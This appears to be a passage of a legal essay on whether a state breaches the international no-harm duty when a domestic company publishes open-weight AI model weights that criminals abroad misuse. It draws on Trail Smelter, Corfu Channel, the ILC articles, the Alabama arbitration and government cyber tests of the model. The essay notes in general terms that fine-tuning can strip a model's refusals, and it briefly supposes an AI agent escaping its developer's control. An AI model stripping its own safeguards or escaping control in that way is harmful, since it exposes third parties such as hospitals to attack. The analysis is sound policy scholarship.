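# Open-weight AI models and the duty of states not to harm other states

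## Open-weight models and the duty not to harm other states

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and together with its architecture (the design that determines how the numbers combine) they are enough to run it. Developers in China and the United States publish the weights of capable models, usually for free. Under the no-harm rule, every state must prevent activities under its jurisdiction from causing significant harm in other states. The rule is part of customary international law, the rules that bind all states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. It developed through disputes over smelter fumes and river pollution, and no court has yet decided whether a state breaches it by letting a domestic company publish a model that criminals abroad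 then use to do damage in a third country.

### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

Most people use AI models through a website or an app, which sends their requests to a model running on machines its developer controls. Businesses often send requests from their own software through an application programming interface (API). Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, which means training it further to change how it behaves. A law firm might do this to make a model better at drafting contracts. In all these arrangements, the developer can guard the weights, read or refuse any request, and close a user's account. A release means publishing the weights for anyone to download. People can then run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't read or refuse their requests or cut off their access.

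Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the consequences of releasing a model's weights in the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment whose advisory panel has members from over 30 countries and international organisations. A downloader can run the model on private hardware or in a rented cloud account, where the developer cannot see how it is used. They can fine-tune it on material the developer would never have allowed and pass on copies, altered or not. They can also remove the safeguards against dangerous requests. Developers teach models to refuse such requests largely through training, so more training can undo the refusals. The filters that providers use to block requests to a hosted model are separate software, which a downloader can leave out. Many users have neither the skill nor any reason to do this, so the concern is about the few who are highly motivated.

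According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 comparison by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a developer who has published a model's weights can no longer monitor use for signs of an attack, ban a user, tighten the safeguards when someone finds a way round them, or withdraw the model. Hosting sites can delete the files, which Bengio and colleagues say is a real obstacle to casual offenders, but anyone who has kept a copy can go on using it.

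This loss of control is also why people want open weights. A clinic can run the model in its own building without sending patient data to a foreign company. Researchers who could never pay the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train a leading model can study one in detail or adapt it to a language that large companies neglect. AISI needs access to weights for part of its own safety research. Anyone applying a legal standard of reasonable care will have to weigh these benefits, and a state that forbade every release would give them all up.

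Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how capable open-weight models were in the second half of 2026. The company announced the model on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July (Sharma, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, 2026). Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights) and compares its test scores with those of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, K3 scored 88.3, against 88.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 43.5 without tools, against 53.3 for Fable 5.

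*moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) puts the K3 download at 1.56 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory, so not everyone can run the model on their own equipment. But on the day of the release seven companies were already selling access to it through the marketplace OpenRouter, and a group with money can rent servers. The licence on the download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, lets any person use, copy, modify, fine-tune, distribute and sell the model. Its main restrictions are commercial. A hosting business whose group takes in more than 20 million US dollars over twelve months needs a separate agreement, and very large products must display the model's name. The licence also requires users to obey applicable law, but this is unlikely to deter criminals.

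Governments have so far treated such releases as a matter of trade and national security. According to Sharma, the US administration was considering putting Moonshot on a trade blacklist and issuing an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, while Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. The Chinese government was reportedly considering export controls on the weights of its laboratories' most advanced models. The no-harm rule instead concerns what the country where a developer works owes to everyone else.

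### The no-harm rule and due diligence

The usual starting point is the *Trail Smelter Arbitration*. A private company ran a smelter at Trail in British Columbia, and its sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia River valley into Washington State, where it damaged land. In a 1935 convention, Canada agreed to pay 350,000 dollars for earlier damage, and the two governments asked a tribunal to decide what was due for later damage and what the smelter must do in future. The tribunal knew of no international decision on air pollution, so it drew on US Supreme Court cases about disputes between American states over sewage and Georgia's complaint about copper smelters across the border in Tennessee.

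In its second decision, in 1941, the tribunal concluded that a state may not use its territory, or "permit the use" of it by others, in a way that injures a neighbouring country through fumes. This applies only if the case is of serious consequence and clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury, and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) includes both conditions with the holding in its case summary. The word "permit" matters most here because a company ran the smelter, and Canada had only allowed it to.

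The tribunal let the plant keep operating under a lasting system of control, with automatic recorders to measure the gas and help the operators limit it. It awarded nothing for the years 1937 to 1940 because the United States had not proved any injury in them. It also cited, with apparent approval, a Swiss case about a shooting range in the canton of Argovia that endangered the neighbouring canton of Soleure. The Swiss Federal Court first stopped the shooting, then let it resume once Argovia had improved the range, although some danger remained. The court thought Soleure's demand for the removal of all danger went too far. So even in its earliest form, the rule allowed some risk across a border.

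The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, has since restated the duty more broadly, drawing on a general principle from its 1949 Corfu Channel judgment. In a 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, it recognised that states have a general obligation to ensure that activities under their jurisdiction and control respect the environment beyond their borders. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river, it held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid activities on its territory that cause significant damage to another state's environment. In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, it rejected some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct cross-border harm, such as damage from a smelter near the border.

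That rejection is useful to anyone who wants to apply the rule to AI, because the harm from a published model is indirect. It does not settle much by itself, though, since all these statements from 1996 onwards concern the environment, and a hospital's computer network is not obviously part of the environment.

The duty is one of due diligence, so a state is judged by its conduct rather than by the result. According to the International Court of Justice, it must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent the harm so far as possible. Under the court's 2025 opinion, a careful state takes appropriate measures, including precautionary ones if necessary, in the light of scientific information and international standards. It also assesses risks and, where appropriate, notifies and consults other states. Passing a law is not enough, because the state must also enforce it with some vigilance.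 How much a state must do varies with its capabilities and the circumstances, so the general standard does not settle what it must do about AI.

The court called the standard for the climate "stringent", and a state harmed by a misused model would want the same standard applied. However, the court's reason may not apply to AI. It relied on the best available science having indisputably established the risk, whereas Bengio and colleagues describe evidence on AI risks as slow to emerge and difficult to assess. Still, the express mention of precautionary measures means that a state cannot simply wait for certainty. The standard for a release would probably depend heavily on what tests of that particular model had shown.

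### The state's omission, the attacker's act and the developer's liability

Under the no-harm rule, a state may have to answer for its own failure to take care when foreign criminals carry out an attack, even though the state itself attacked nobody.

Governments raised a version of this objection in the climate proceedings, arguing that the emissions of private companies are not acts of the state. The International Court of Justice answered that due diligence obliges states to regulate private actors. A state is therefore responsible for its own action or omission, such as not passing the necessary legislation, and the question of attributing the companies' conduct to it "does not arise".

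Attribution means treating an act or omission as a state's own in law. It is straightforward for the state's organs. If a defence ministry trained a model and posted the weights, or an intelligence service carried out the attack, that would be an act of the state. A victim who could prove either would have a different, and quite possibly easier, case from the one considered here. When the developer is an ordinary company and the attackers are ordinary criminals, the victim does not need to show that the government directed any of them. It has to show what the legislature and the regulators did or did not do.

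The 1941 Trail Smelter award is a little confusing on this point. The tribunal held Canada responsible in international law "for the conduct of the Trail Smelter", which sounds like attributing a private company's acts to the state. But in the next sentence it described the government's duty to see to it that this conduct met Canada's obligations, which is a duty to take care. The second reading fits the 2025 opinion much better.

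The developer's liability under domestic law is a separate matter. A hospital might sue the developer for negligence in a national court, which would apply national law to a dispute between private parties and might never consider the government's conduct. Moonshot's licence disclaims all liability "in an action of contract, tort or otherwise". That clause may limit claims by people who accept the licence, but a hospital that never downloaded the model has not accepted its terms, and a company's licence cannot release a state from a duty it owes to another state.

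*Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), a set of draft articles with commentary by the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, separates the state's liability from the operator's. According to the commentary, different standards, burdens of proof and remedies apply to each. *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023) traces the separation to a long argument. Julio Barbosa, who led the Commission's work on the subject from 1985 to 1996, first wanted states to be strictly liable for harm from hazardous activities, however careful they had been. Opponents pointed out that the activities were lawful. Barbosa then proposed that the state should be liable for a lack of due diligence and the operator for the harm itself, without proof of fault.

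A developer might owe damages under its national law even if its government had supervised it well and so had not breached its duty to other states. A government might also be in breach when no domestic court would hold the developer liable, perhaps because the government had never passed a law under which anyone could sue.

According to the International Law Commission, a state's failure in its duty of prevention does not imply that the activity itself is prohibited. A ruling that a state had been careless about the release of one model would therefore not outlaw open-weight models in general.

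### A test case and its five premises

Suppose a developer in state A publishes the weights of a capable model. A criminal group in state B downloads them, fine-tunes the model until it no longer refuses to help with hacking, and uses it to disable hospital computer systems in state C, harming people there. C chooses not to pursue the developer and brings a claim against A.

The case is invented, but tests give some idea of how far it is from reality. The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined K3 together in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which the model had to attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines in 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one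 attempt out of ten. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. A separate test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome was being able to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, which K3 never achieved and the leading models achieved for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks, so the group in B might not need the fine-tuning.

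UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders or alarms, and its designers had deliberately included a route for the attack. A badly maintained clinic may resemble that network, but a large hospital with a security team does not, so a realistic version of the case would need either a poorly defended victim or a stronger model than K3.

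C might also have a claim against B, from whose territory the group operates. That would not in itself defeat C's claim against A, because the United Nations court held in 2025 that an injured state may invoke the responsibility of each wrongdoing state separately.

Against A, C needs five premises, and the claim fails if any one of them is false.

| Premise | Where it is tested |
|---|---|
| 1. The no-harm rule covers the release of weights. | "Whether the duty covers publishing a file, and which state owes it"; "Release compared with exporting arms, waste, organisms and fuel" |
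| 2. The misuse by the group in B does not excuse A. | "Misuse by foreign actors between release and harm" |
| 3. The risk was foreseeable, and the release added to it. | "How much risk one release adds when others would release too" |
| 4. A had reasonable means of prevention. | "Publication as an export in export control law"; "What it means that a release cannot be undone" |
| 5. A did not use them. | "What a careful state would require before release" |

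The misuse in B matters to both breach and reparation (what a state owes for injury caused by its breach, such as compensation), which have different requirements. In the 2025 opinion, the United Nations court said that responsibility itself does not require a state to have caused damage. To obtain reparation, however, the injured state must show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. C could therefore establish that A had been careless and still recover nothing for the hospitals if the judges thought that the group's own decision to attack made the connection between A's carelessness and the damage too weak.

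On foreseeability, Pemmaraju reports that in 1989 Barbosa proposed that a state should have obligations only if it "knew or had means of knowing" that the risky activity was going on. Many had in mind Bhopal, India, where gas escaped from a chemical plant controlled by the American company Union Carbide. Developing countries feared that they would have to answer for hazards that only a foreign corporation understood. A later draft, which presumed that the state knew unless evidence showed otherwise, did not satisfy them either.

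With AI, this knowledge may be easier to obtain. Moonshot announced the release of its weights eleven days in advance, and UK AISI and CAISI first published their assessment four days before the release, then updated it in August. A government with its own testing institute would struggle to plead ignorance in such a case. A small state that hosts one start-up and employs nobody able to test the start-up's model could plead ignorance more convincingly, and the court's allowance for differing capabilities would help its case.

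C must also name a specific measure that A should have taken, such as requiring a test before release or creating a power to delay publication, and show that A could reasonably have taken it. If A's law already included such a measure, the argument would be about enforcement, including whether anyone checked that the developer ran the test and whether anyone read the results before the weights were released.

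## Whether the duty covers publishing a file, and which state owes it

The International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles on prevention (the ILC Prevention Articles) are the most detailed written version of the no-harm rule, but they fit a published model less well than any other version.

### Physical consequences and the stockpile example

Article 1 covers activities that international law does not prohibit and that involve a risk of causing significant transboundary harm "through their physical consequences". Most of this fits C's claim. No rule of international law forbids publishing weights. The articles define harm as harm to persons, property or the environment, so harm to a hospital counts as much as harm to a river. Significant harm need only be more than detectable, and a low probability of disastrous harm is a sufficient risk. It also doesn't matter that nobody had open-weight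 models in mind in 2001. The Commission considered listing hazardous activities but decided against it, partly because new technology would soon make the list out of date.

The word "physical" causes the difficulty. The International Law Commission explains in paragraph 18 of its commentary to article 1 that it left out harm from states' monetary, socio-economic and similar policies to keep the subject manageable. Paragraph 19 requires a physical link between the activity and its effects abroad. The harm must arise from the activity's very nature and physical quality, "in response to a natural law" and "not from an intervening policy decision".

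The Commission's example is a weapons stockpile. Storing weapons does not mean that anyone will use them in a war, so the articles do not treat such use as a risk of storing them. The articles may still apply to the stockpile, because explosives can go off by accident and the blast can cross a border.

Published weights do nothing until somebody runs them, whereas the smelter's fumes drifted into Washington State regardless of what anyone there decided. The hospitals in C suffer because a group in B chooses to attack them. Publishing a model also has no real counterpart to the accident at the depot. An AI agent that escaped its developer's control and damaged foreign systems would be closer, but that could happen without any release.

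On any ordinary reading, the articles do not cover a release followed by misuse. C's lawyers might argue that misuse by a criminal gang is different from a state's use of its weapons. Paragraph 18 is about the policies of states, and armies normally use their stockpiles on a government's orders, so perhaps the commentary excludes only harm that depends on a government's later choice. That reading is possible, but the harm would still have to flow from the physical quality of publishing a file, and weights are dangerous because of the information in them.

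A better reply is that the articles define only their own scope, not the limits of customary law. The Commission gave a practical reason for requiring physical consequences, and did not find that states recognise no duty beyond them. Coco and Dias (2024) take this approach in *'Handle with Care'*, a chapter on due diligence and AI. They trace the no-harm rule to disputes over weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda, and argue that state practice extends it to some non-physical harm, such as anxiety about possible nuclear damage.

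This helps C less than it seems to, because anxiety about a nuclear accident, though a non-physical harm, has a physical source, whereas the physical harm in C's hospitals comes from information. Coco and Dias also quote Robert Quentin-Baxter, who led the Commission's work on the topic in the early 1980s, as saying that nobody meant to confine it to ecology. But in the same sentence he describes the topic as "activities involving the physical uses of territory". His statement answers the objection that the rule is only about the environment, but not the objection that it covers only physical activities.

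The most useful example for those who argue that the duty covers publishing a file is a 1936 treaty on broadcasting. Its parties must ensure that transmissions from their territory do not incite war. Incitement does harm only when listeners act on it, so some states have accepted a duty over information that leaves their territory and causes harm through other people's decisions. However, a treaty binds only its parties, and a sceptic would ask why they needed one if customary law already covered the matter.

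### Corfu Channel and the use of territory

C has another source of law, which has no condition about physical consequences. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers, *Saumarez* and *Volage*, struck mines in Albanian waters in the North Corfu Channel, killing 44 men and injuring 42. Three weeks later, British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines there. The dispute went to the International Court of Justice (1949).

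The court never established who had laid the mines. Britain made little attempt to prove that Albania had done it, since Albania had no navy. Britain mainly argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance. The court found the evidence insufficient for such a serious charge, which left the question of what Albania knew.

The International Court of Justice held that a state's control of its territory does not by itself prove that it knew, or ought to have known, of an unlawful act there. But the court also held that because a victim state can rarely gather evidence inside another state, it may rely more freely on inference, as long as the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt. The inferences against Albania were strong. Albania watched the channel so closely that its coastal guns had fired in the direction of British cruisers that May. Laying the mines would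 have taken at least two hours, and the nearest was only 500 metres from the shore. The court's experts ran a blacked-out boat along the coast on a moonless night, and people at one of the lookout posts saw and heard it.

The International Court of Justice's summary of its judgment, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), gives the vote to hold Albania responsible as 11 to 5. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the minefield in its waters, and so had to notify shipping and warn the approaching warships. Albania did nothing in the almost two hours between sighting the squadron and the first explosion. The court derived the duty to warn from elementary considerations of humanity, the freedom of maritime communication, and each state's obligation not to "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts contrary to other states' rights.

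The attraction for C is obvious. Somebody else's deliberate act did the damage, nobody ever identified the culprits, and Albania still owed compensation.

But the mines were in Albanian waters when the destroyers hit them. When the group in B attacks, it has its own copy of the weights on its own machines and may have no further contact with A, so it is hard to see how the group is using A's territory.

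C could answer that the relevant use is the release, which did take place in A, but it is the attack that violates C's rights, not the publication in itself, and the attack happens elsewhere. C would do better to argue that people use A's territory whenever they download the file from a server there, because supplying the means for an attack is a fairly natural sense of "use". An 1872 arbitration over the *Alabama*, a warship that did its damage after leaving Britain, also suggests that a state's responsibility need not end just because the means of harm has left its territory.

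The argument from downloads works only while a server in A holds the file. The requirement that a state "knowingly" allow its territory to be used for harm is also harder to meet here. Albania knew of a particular minefield in a particular channel, whereas A knows at most that some of the many people downloading the model will probably misuse it.

Coco and Dias would hold a state responsible for harm it should have known about, even if it did not actually know. They imagine a state A that lets companies on its territory use facial recognition software on ethnic groups in a state B, although the software was never trained to recognise those groups. Since this kind of failure is well documented, A should have known that the software could harm B and its nationals. But the companies in this example use the software themselves, so the example does not cover a company that publishes software for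 a stranger abroad to run.

### The dispute over a general duty

All this assumes that the obligation in the 1949 judgment applies beyond the sea, which is now disputed. In *Cyber Diligence*, Bannelier-Christakis (2015) wrote that everybody agreed the obligation expressed a general principle of international law. Kenny (2023) rejects any general duty of this kind in an article on cyber operations. The EJIL: Talk! blog post *A general obligation of due diligence in international law?* makes much the same case and extends it to AI.

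Coco and Dias hold that international law is "technology-neutral", so both the Corfu Channel principle and the no-harm rule apply to AI. In their view, the Corfu Channel principle applies only to acts contrary to another state's rights, while the no-harm rule also covers lawful activities.

Kenny objects that due diligence is only a standard of care and has to attach to a primary rule, one that tells states what they must do. He argues that in Corfu Channel this rule was the right of innocent passage, which lets foreign ships pass peacefully through a state's coastal waters, and that in the pollution cases it was environmental law. He finds no such rule for cyber operations, because there is too little state practice and too little *opinio juris* (states' acceptance of a practice as law).

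Coco and Dias also describe due diligence as a standard found inside other obligations, but the two sides disagree about whether the sentence from 1949 is itself a primary rule. The wording favours Coco and Dias, because the court listed the freedom of maritime communication separately, and the obligation about territory would add little if it meant the same thing. Even the EJIL: Talk! post concedes that nothing in the passage limits the reasoning to the seas.

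However, neither party disputed this principle, and the court stated it in a single sentence without developing it. Albania's own counsel had accepted that Albania would be responsible if it had learned of the minelaying in time to warn the ships. The court faulted Albania for failing to give a warning. The EJIL: Talk! post stresses that a duty to prevent the harmful act itself goes further than anything the court wrote. If C relied on Corfu Channel alone, A might have met its duty by telling other governments what the model could do.

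Both sceptical pieces also cite the court's 2007 judgment in Bosnia's case against Serbia under the Genocide Convention. The court said there that the content of a duty to prevent varies from one instrument to another, and that it was not trying to establish general case law. Kenny treats this as an explicit warning against carrying due diligence from one field into another. That seems too strong, because the court only declined to lay down a general rule and did not hold that none exists.

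Governments' positions are a more serious problem for C. In 2021 a United Nations group of experts from 25 states, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts committed by computer. They classed this as a "voluntary, non-binding norm". In a parallel process open to all states, governments could not agree on any wording. This does not quite settle the matter, although Kenny thinks it does, because the same experts wrote that norms and existing law "sit alongside each other", and a voluntary norm can overlap with a binding rule. Still, governments that thought they were already bound had little reason to choose the word "voluntary".

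Individual governments are divided. Ireland considers due diligence a primary rule, one whose breach makes a state internationally responsible. The EJIL: Talk! post lists fourteen governments, mostly European, whose statements may support a binding duty, though it calls Japan's ambiguous. The African Union, which has 55 members, has also affirmed the Corfu Channel obligation. According to *Due diligence*, a page from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, the Union adds that due diligence "operates in the context of other primary rules", which is close to Kenny's formula.

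Argentina, Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States are among the states that doubt the duty exists. The US government has said it has not identified the practice and *opinio juris* that would support a general obligation, and the EJIL: Talk! post counts China among the states that use non-mandatory language. So neither the United States nor China, the two countries that matter most for open-weight models, has clearly accepted the duty C would invoke. A state that persistently objects to a customary rule while it is forming can avoid being bound by it, and the United States might try to argue that it had done so.

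The no-harm rule in particular has even less support. Nearly all the governments that favour a binding duty in cyberspace rely on Corfu Channel, and the post names only Costa Rica and Norway as referring to transboundary harm. The court did not say whether a broader duty covers harm other than environmental harm, according to notes to an episode of the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast.

The EJIL: Talk! post also questions how far a general duty would extend, and asks whether the United States must prevent people from using OpenAI's voice cloning tool, or large language models, for harassment, crime or political disinformation abroad. It lists banking collapses, infectious diseases, arms sales and journalism as other sources of harm to foreign states, and suggests that a general duty would turn many such harms into grounds for countermeasures (acts of retaliation that would otherwise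 be unlawful). Coco and Dias partly answer this concern, since they think a state breaches the no-harm rule only if harm occurs and the state then fails to compensate the victim. But their view is hard to reconcile with the court's 2025 view that responsibility does not require damage.

A simpler answer is that due diligence demands only reasonable measures, so a duty with a wide scope need not produce many breaches. Journalism is an awkward example for C, because it also consists of publishing information that strangers may act on. If a rule made A responsible for the misuse of a file, it would be hard to stop that rule from also covering chemistry textbooks and published security research.

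A court could reasonably find that Corfu Channel states a general duty. But it would have to go much further to hold that a company's publication of a file amounts to using state A's territory for an attack that someone else later launches from state B.

### The right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, avoid the question of territory. They start from the chance that AI could cause human extinction, which experts cannot measure but generally agree is above zero. They then turn to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when an activity could cause significant harm and delay might have irreversible consequences. They argue that if this is a general principle of international law, the right to life in human rights law obliges states to regulate AI development now.

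The argument does not fit C's claim well. Disabling a hospital is terrible but falls far short of extinction, and a duty to regulate development would apply whether or not the developer published the weights. C could apply the reasoning to a model that might help someone cause mass deaths, but it would then have to show that A owes a duty to patients in C, and states generally owe human rights duties only to people within their own jurisdiction. The step from precaution to a general principle is also open to dispute. Kenny, criticising similar arguments about due diligence, notes that members of the International Law Commission and government delegates have worried that such principles could become "custom-lite", binding states without the evidence that customary law requires.

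### Which state is the state of origin

If some version of the duty applies, C must identify the state that owes it. In the original example, everything before the download happened in A, but releases often involve several states. Suppose the developer works in A and uploads the weights to a server in D, through a hosting platform run by a company based in E. A hobbyist in F then removes the safeguards by fine-tuning and publishes the altered copy.

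Under the International Law Commission's Prevention Articles, the state of origin is the one in whose territory, or otherwise under whose jurisdiction or control, the activities "are planned or are carried out". The Commission treats an activity's location in a state's territory as conclusive evidence of that state's jurisdiction, and if other states have competing jurisdiction, the territorial state prevails. Where several states have concurrent jurisdiction, each must comply with the articles individually and, when appropriate, jointly with the others. The Commission did not claim to have resolved every conflict of jurisdiction, and its examples are ships and reservoirs, so applying the definition to a file takes some interpretation.

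It becomes easier once a release is broken down into the separate things that people do.

| Who acts | What they do | State of origin for that activity | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer in A | Decides to publish and uploads the weights | A, by territory | The activity may be over within hours |
| Server operator in D | Stores the file and sends out copies | D, by territory | D may not know that the file is there |
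| Hosting platform based in E | Runs the site and can delete the file | E, by jurisdiction over the company | D has the stronger claim to jurisdiction over the server |
| Fine-tuner in F | Removes the safeguards and publishes a new copy | F, by territory | The person may be anonymous |

The case for A is the strongest. Even if the developer's staff flew to another country to upload the file, the word "planned" would still cover A, because they planned the release there.

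D's only link may be territorial. Hosting companies can copy popular files to data centres in many countries, and under Corfu Channel a state's control of the territory where a server is located does not show that the state knows what the server holds. The 2021 UN norm also covers wrongful acts "transiting through" a state's territory. Kenny observes that an ordinary email may cross several countries. If passage through a cable counted as use of a state's territory, one download could involve half a dozen states, and only the knowledge requirement would keep them out of the dispute.

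E is in a better position to act than D, because it can order the company to take the file down wherever the servers are. Whether E has a duty to do so depends on the version of the rule. One version is in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an academic restatement of the law on cyber operations that the EJIL: Talk! post criticises. It covers a state's territory and infrastructure under its "governmental control", which does not include a private platform's servers abroad. The International Law Commission's broader notion of jurisdiction covers any activity over which international law authorises a state to exercise authority, and that would normally include the conduct of a company based in that state.

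The division of the duty between these states can also change over time. The Commission gives the example of a perfectly safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake, so that continuing to operate it becomes an activity involving risk. Suppose that A's developer publishes a model that any properly informed observer would have thought harmless, and six months later researchers discover that a little fine-tuning makes it good at breaking into hospital networks. The developer has finished its part by then, but the platform is still distributing copies. From then on, E and D would bear more of the duty than A.

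F owes the duty for the altered copy, since making and publishing it is a new activity on F's territory. A still owes the duty for the original release. In C's case, the group did its own fine-tuning in B, so B is both the fine-tuner's state and the state from which the attack came.

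## Misuse by foreign actors between release and harm

After the release in A, the group in B decides to download the model, alter it and attack the hospitals in C. Lawyers call such a decision an intervening act, meaning a free choice by another person that comes between the state's failure and the harm. A's lawyers would argue that the criminals caused the damage, and that no government can be held responsible for what strangers on another continent choose to do with a model.

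A could use this argument to claim that it had no obligation to protect C from other people's crimes and so breached no duty. Or it could admit that it was careless and use the argument only to avoid paying for the hospitals.

### Breach, reparation and other people's choices

Blaming other people is a weak defence to breach of a duty to guard against them. A bank that leaves its vault open can't excuse itself by saying that the thief chose to steal, because the vault is there to stop thieves. International law imposes similar duties. The International Court of Justice held Iran responsible for failing to protect the US embassy in Tehran when militants seized it in 1979, although it did not treat the militants as agents of the Iranian state at that stage. Albania's responsibility for the mines in the Corfu Channel also did not depend on who had laid them.

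A long chain of events does not rule out a duty to prevent harm either. In the general commentary to its Prevention Articles, the International Law Commission observes that people have become better at tracing harm back to an activity, even through "several intermediate links", and concludes that operators must take all steps necessary to prevent harm. This helps C only a little, because the Commission was describing a physical link between the activity and the harm. The intermediate links it had in mind were probably things like wind and groundwater rather than human decisions.

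The group's choice still matters to whether A breached its duty, because a state has to guard only against harm it could foresee. The common knowledge that criminals misuse software is probably not enough to make A careless. A test report that the model can break into a network like a small clinic's would be much stronger evidence that A could have foreseen the attack.

Under article 31 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on the responsibility of states for internationally wrongful acts, a responsible state must make full reparation for the injury its wrongful act caused. The Commission explains in its commentary that a factual link between the act and the injury is necessary but not enough, because some injuries are too remote. Tribunals have variously asked whether the injury was direct, foreseeable or proximate, and the Commission did not settle on one test. It suggested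 that it may matter whether the state's organs caused the harm deliberately, and whether the harm falls within the scope of the rule the state broke, given that rule's purpose.

Nobody in A's government meant to hurt patients in C, so C has to rely on the purpose of the rule. If a court has defined A's duty as taking reasonable care to stop companies on its territory from handing dangerous tools to criminals abroad, a criminal attack is exactly the harm the duty exists to prevent, and A could hardly call it remote. But if the court has defined the duty as controlling hazards that spread by themselves, like fumes, the attack falls outside its purpose. The second premise of C's claim therefore depends on the first, and if C only just wins on scope, it could easily lose on reparation.

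The Commission also considered harm with more than one cause, such as the Tehran hostage-taking and the Corfu Channel mines. It found that tribunals do not normally reduce what a state owes just because someone else's act contributed, unless part of the injury can be separated from the state's failure. So if the link between A's carelessness and the damage is close enough, A may owe compensation for all of it.

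The victim's own negligence, by contrast, can reduce the award. If hospital managers in C had ignored security updates for years, leaving their networks as poorly defended as the simulated one that K3 broke into, A would ask the judges to reduce the compensation.

In 2022 the International Court of Justice went further when it ruled on the reparation Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Uganda had occupied the Congolese district of Ituri and failed in its duty to prevent abuses by armed groups there, so the court required Uganda to prove that a particular injury in Ituri did not result from this failure. C would like the burden of proof reversed in the same way. But Uganda had soldiers in Ituri, and A has no comparable power over a gang's computers in B.

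### The Alabama arbitration

The closest precedent for C is *The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims* (1872), in which an arbitration tribunal held Britain responsible for what Confederate crews did with ships from private British yards. During the American Civil War, the Confederacy (the southern states that had broken away from the United States) bought ships in Britain, which had proclaimed its neutrality on 13 May 1861. A Liverpool yard built one vessel known at first only by the number 290. American diplomats warned the British government about it while the yard was still building it. The government eventually ordered its officials to detain the ship, but the order came too late to be carried out.

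The ship that became the Confederate cruiser *Alabama* left Britain in July 1862 without its guns. Two other vessels, the *Agrippina* and the *Bahama*, also sailed from Britain to equip and arm it near Terceira in the Azores. The *Alabama* reportedly captured and destroyed seventy American vessels. A Confederate officer chose all the targets, and the British government did not want the attacks.

After the war, the two governments agreed in the Treaty of Washington of 8 May 1871 to submit the American claims to five arbitrators. The American arbitrator, Charles Francis Adams, had been the US minister in London during the war and had delivered warnings about the ships himself, so he would probably not be considered impartial today. The others came from Britain, Italy, Switzerland and Brazil.

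The treaty also laid down three rules for the arbitrators to apply. The first required a neutral government to use due diligence to prevent anyone within its jurisdiction from fitting out, arming or equipping a vessel that it had "reasonable ground to believe" was intended for war against a country with which it was at peace. The government also had to try to stop such a vessel from leaving if it had been "specially adapted" for war, in whole or in part, within its jurisdiction. The second rule barred a neutral from letting either side use its ports as a base for naval operations, or to renew its arms or recruit men. The third required due diligence in the neutral's own ports, and over everyone within its jurisdiction, to prevent breaches of these obligations.

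All five arbitrators found that Britain had failed in its duties over the *Alabama*, though the British member, Sir Alexander Cockburn, gave his own reasons and later refused to sign the award. The majority held that Britain had taken no effective measures in time, despite the warnings. Its later attempts to catch the ship were too feeble to release it from the responsibility already incurred, and several of its colonies had freely admitted the *Alabama* to their ports instead of proceeding against it, as they should have. The arbitrators also held that Britain could not justify its failure by pleading that it lacked sufficient legal means to act.

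C can cite this last holding if A argues that it had no lawful way to act because no statute let an official delay the model's publication. If that were a good defence, the states that had legislated least would be the safest from claims. But C must still show that a careful state would have given itself the power, because the arbitrators held only that a gap in Britain's own law was not in itself a defence.

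C would do better to rely on the result of the arbitration, in which Britain had to pay even though Confederate officers had made every decision to attack, than on a sentence that The London Gazette, the British government's official newspaper, printed with the award. In that sentence, the arbitrators wrote that the "ultimate step" that completes an offence cannot absolve the offender. Read alone, this seems to reject intervening acts as a defence, but the offender isn't Britain. The arbitrators were explaining that the Confederate government could not wipe out the original violation of British neutrality by formally commissioning the ship as a man-of-war afterwards.

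The *Florida*, another ship from Liverpool, fits the example of the model even better in one respect. It left Britain under the name *Oreto*. After a court at Nassau cleared it, it took on its weapons at Green Cay in the Bahamas, with help from a British vessel. It later entered the Confederate port of Mobile and stayed for four months. The arbitrators held Britain responsible by four votes to one, finding that neither the Nassau judgment nor the stay at Mobile relieved Britain of the responsibility it already had.

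The ship's stay at Mobile is the closest parallel in the award to a gang keeping a downloaded model on its own machines for months before using it. If time in the attacker's hands did not break the connection between release and harm for a ship, it is hard to see why it should for a file. A domestic ruling that a developer broke no law would be like the acquittal at Nassau, and would not settle what A owes to C.

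### Why the Sea King was different

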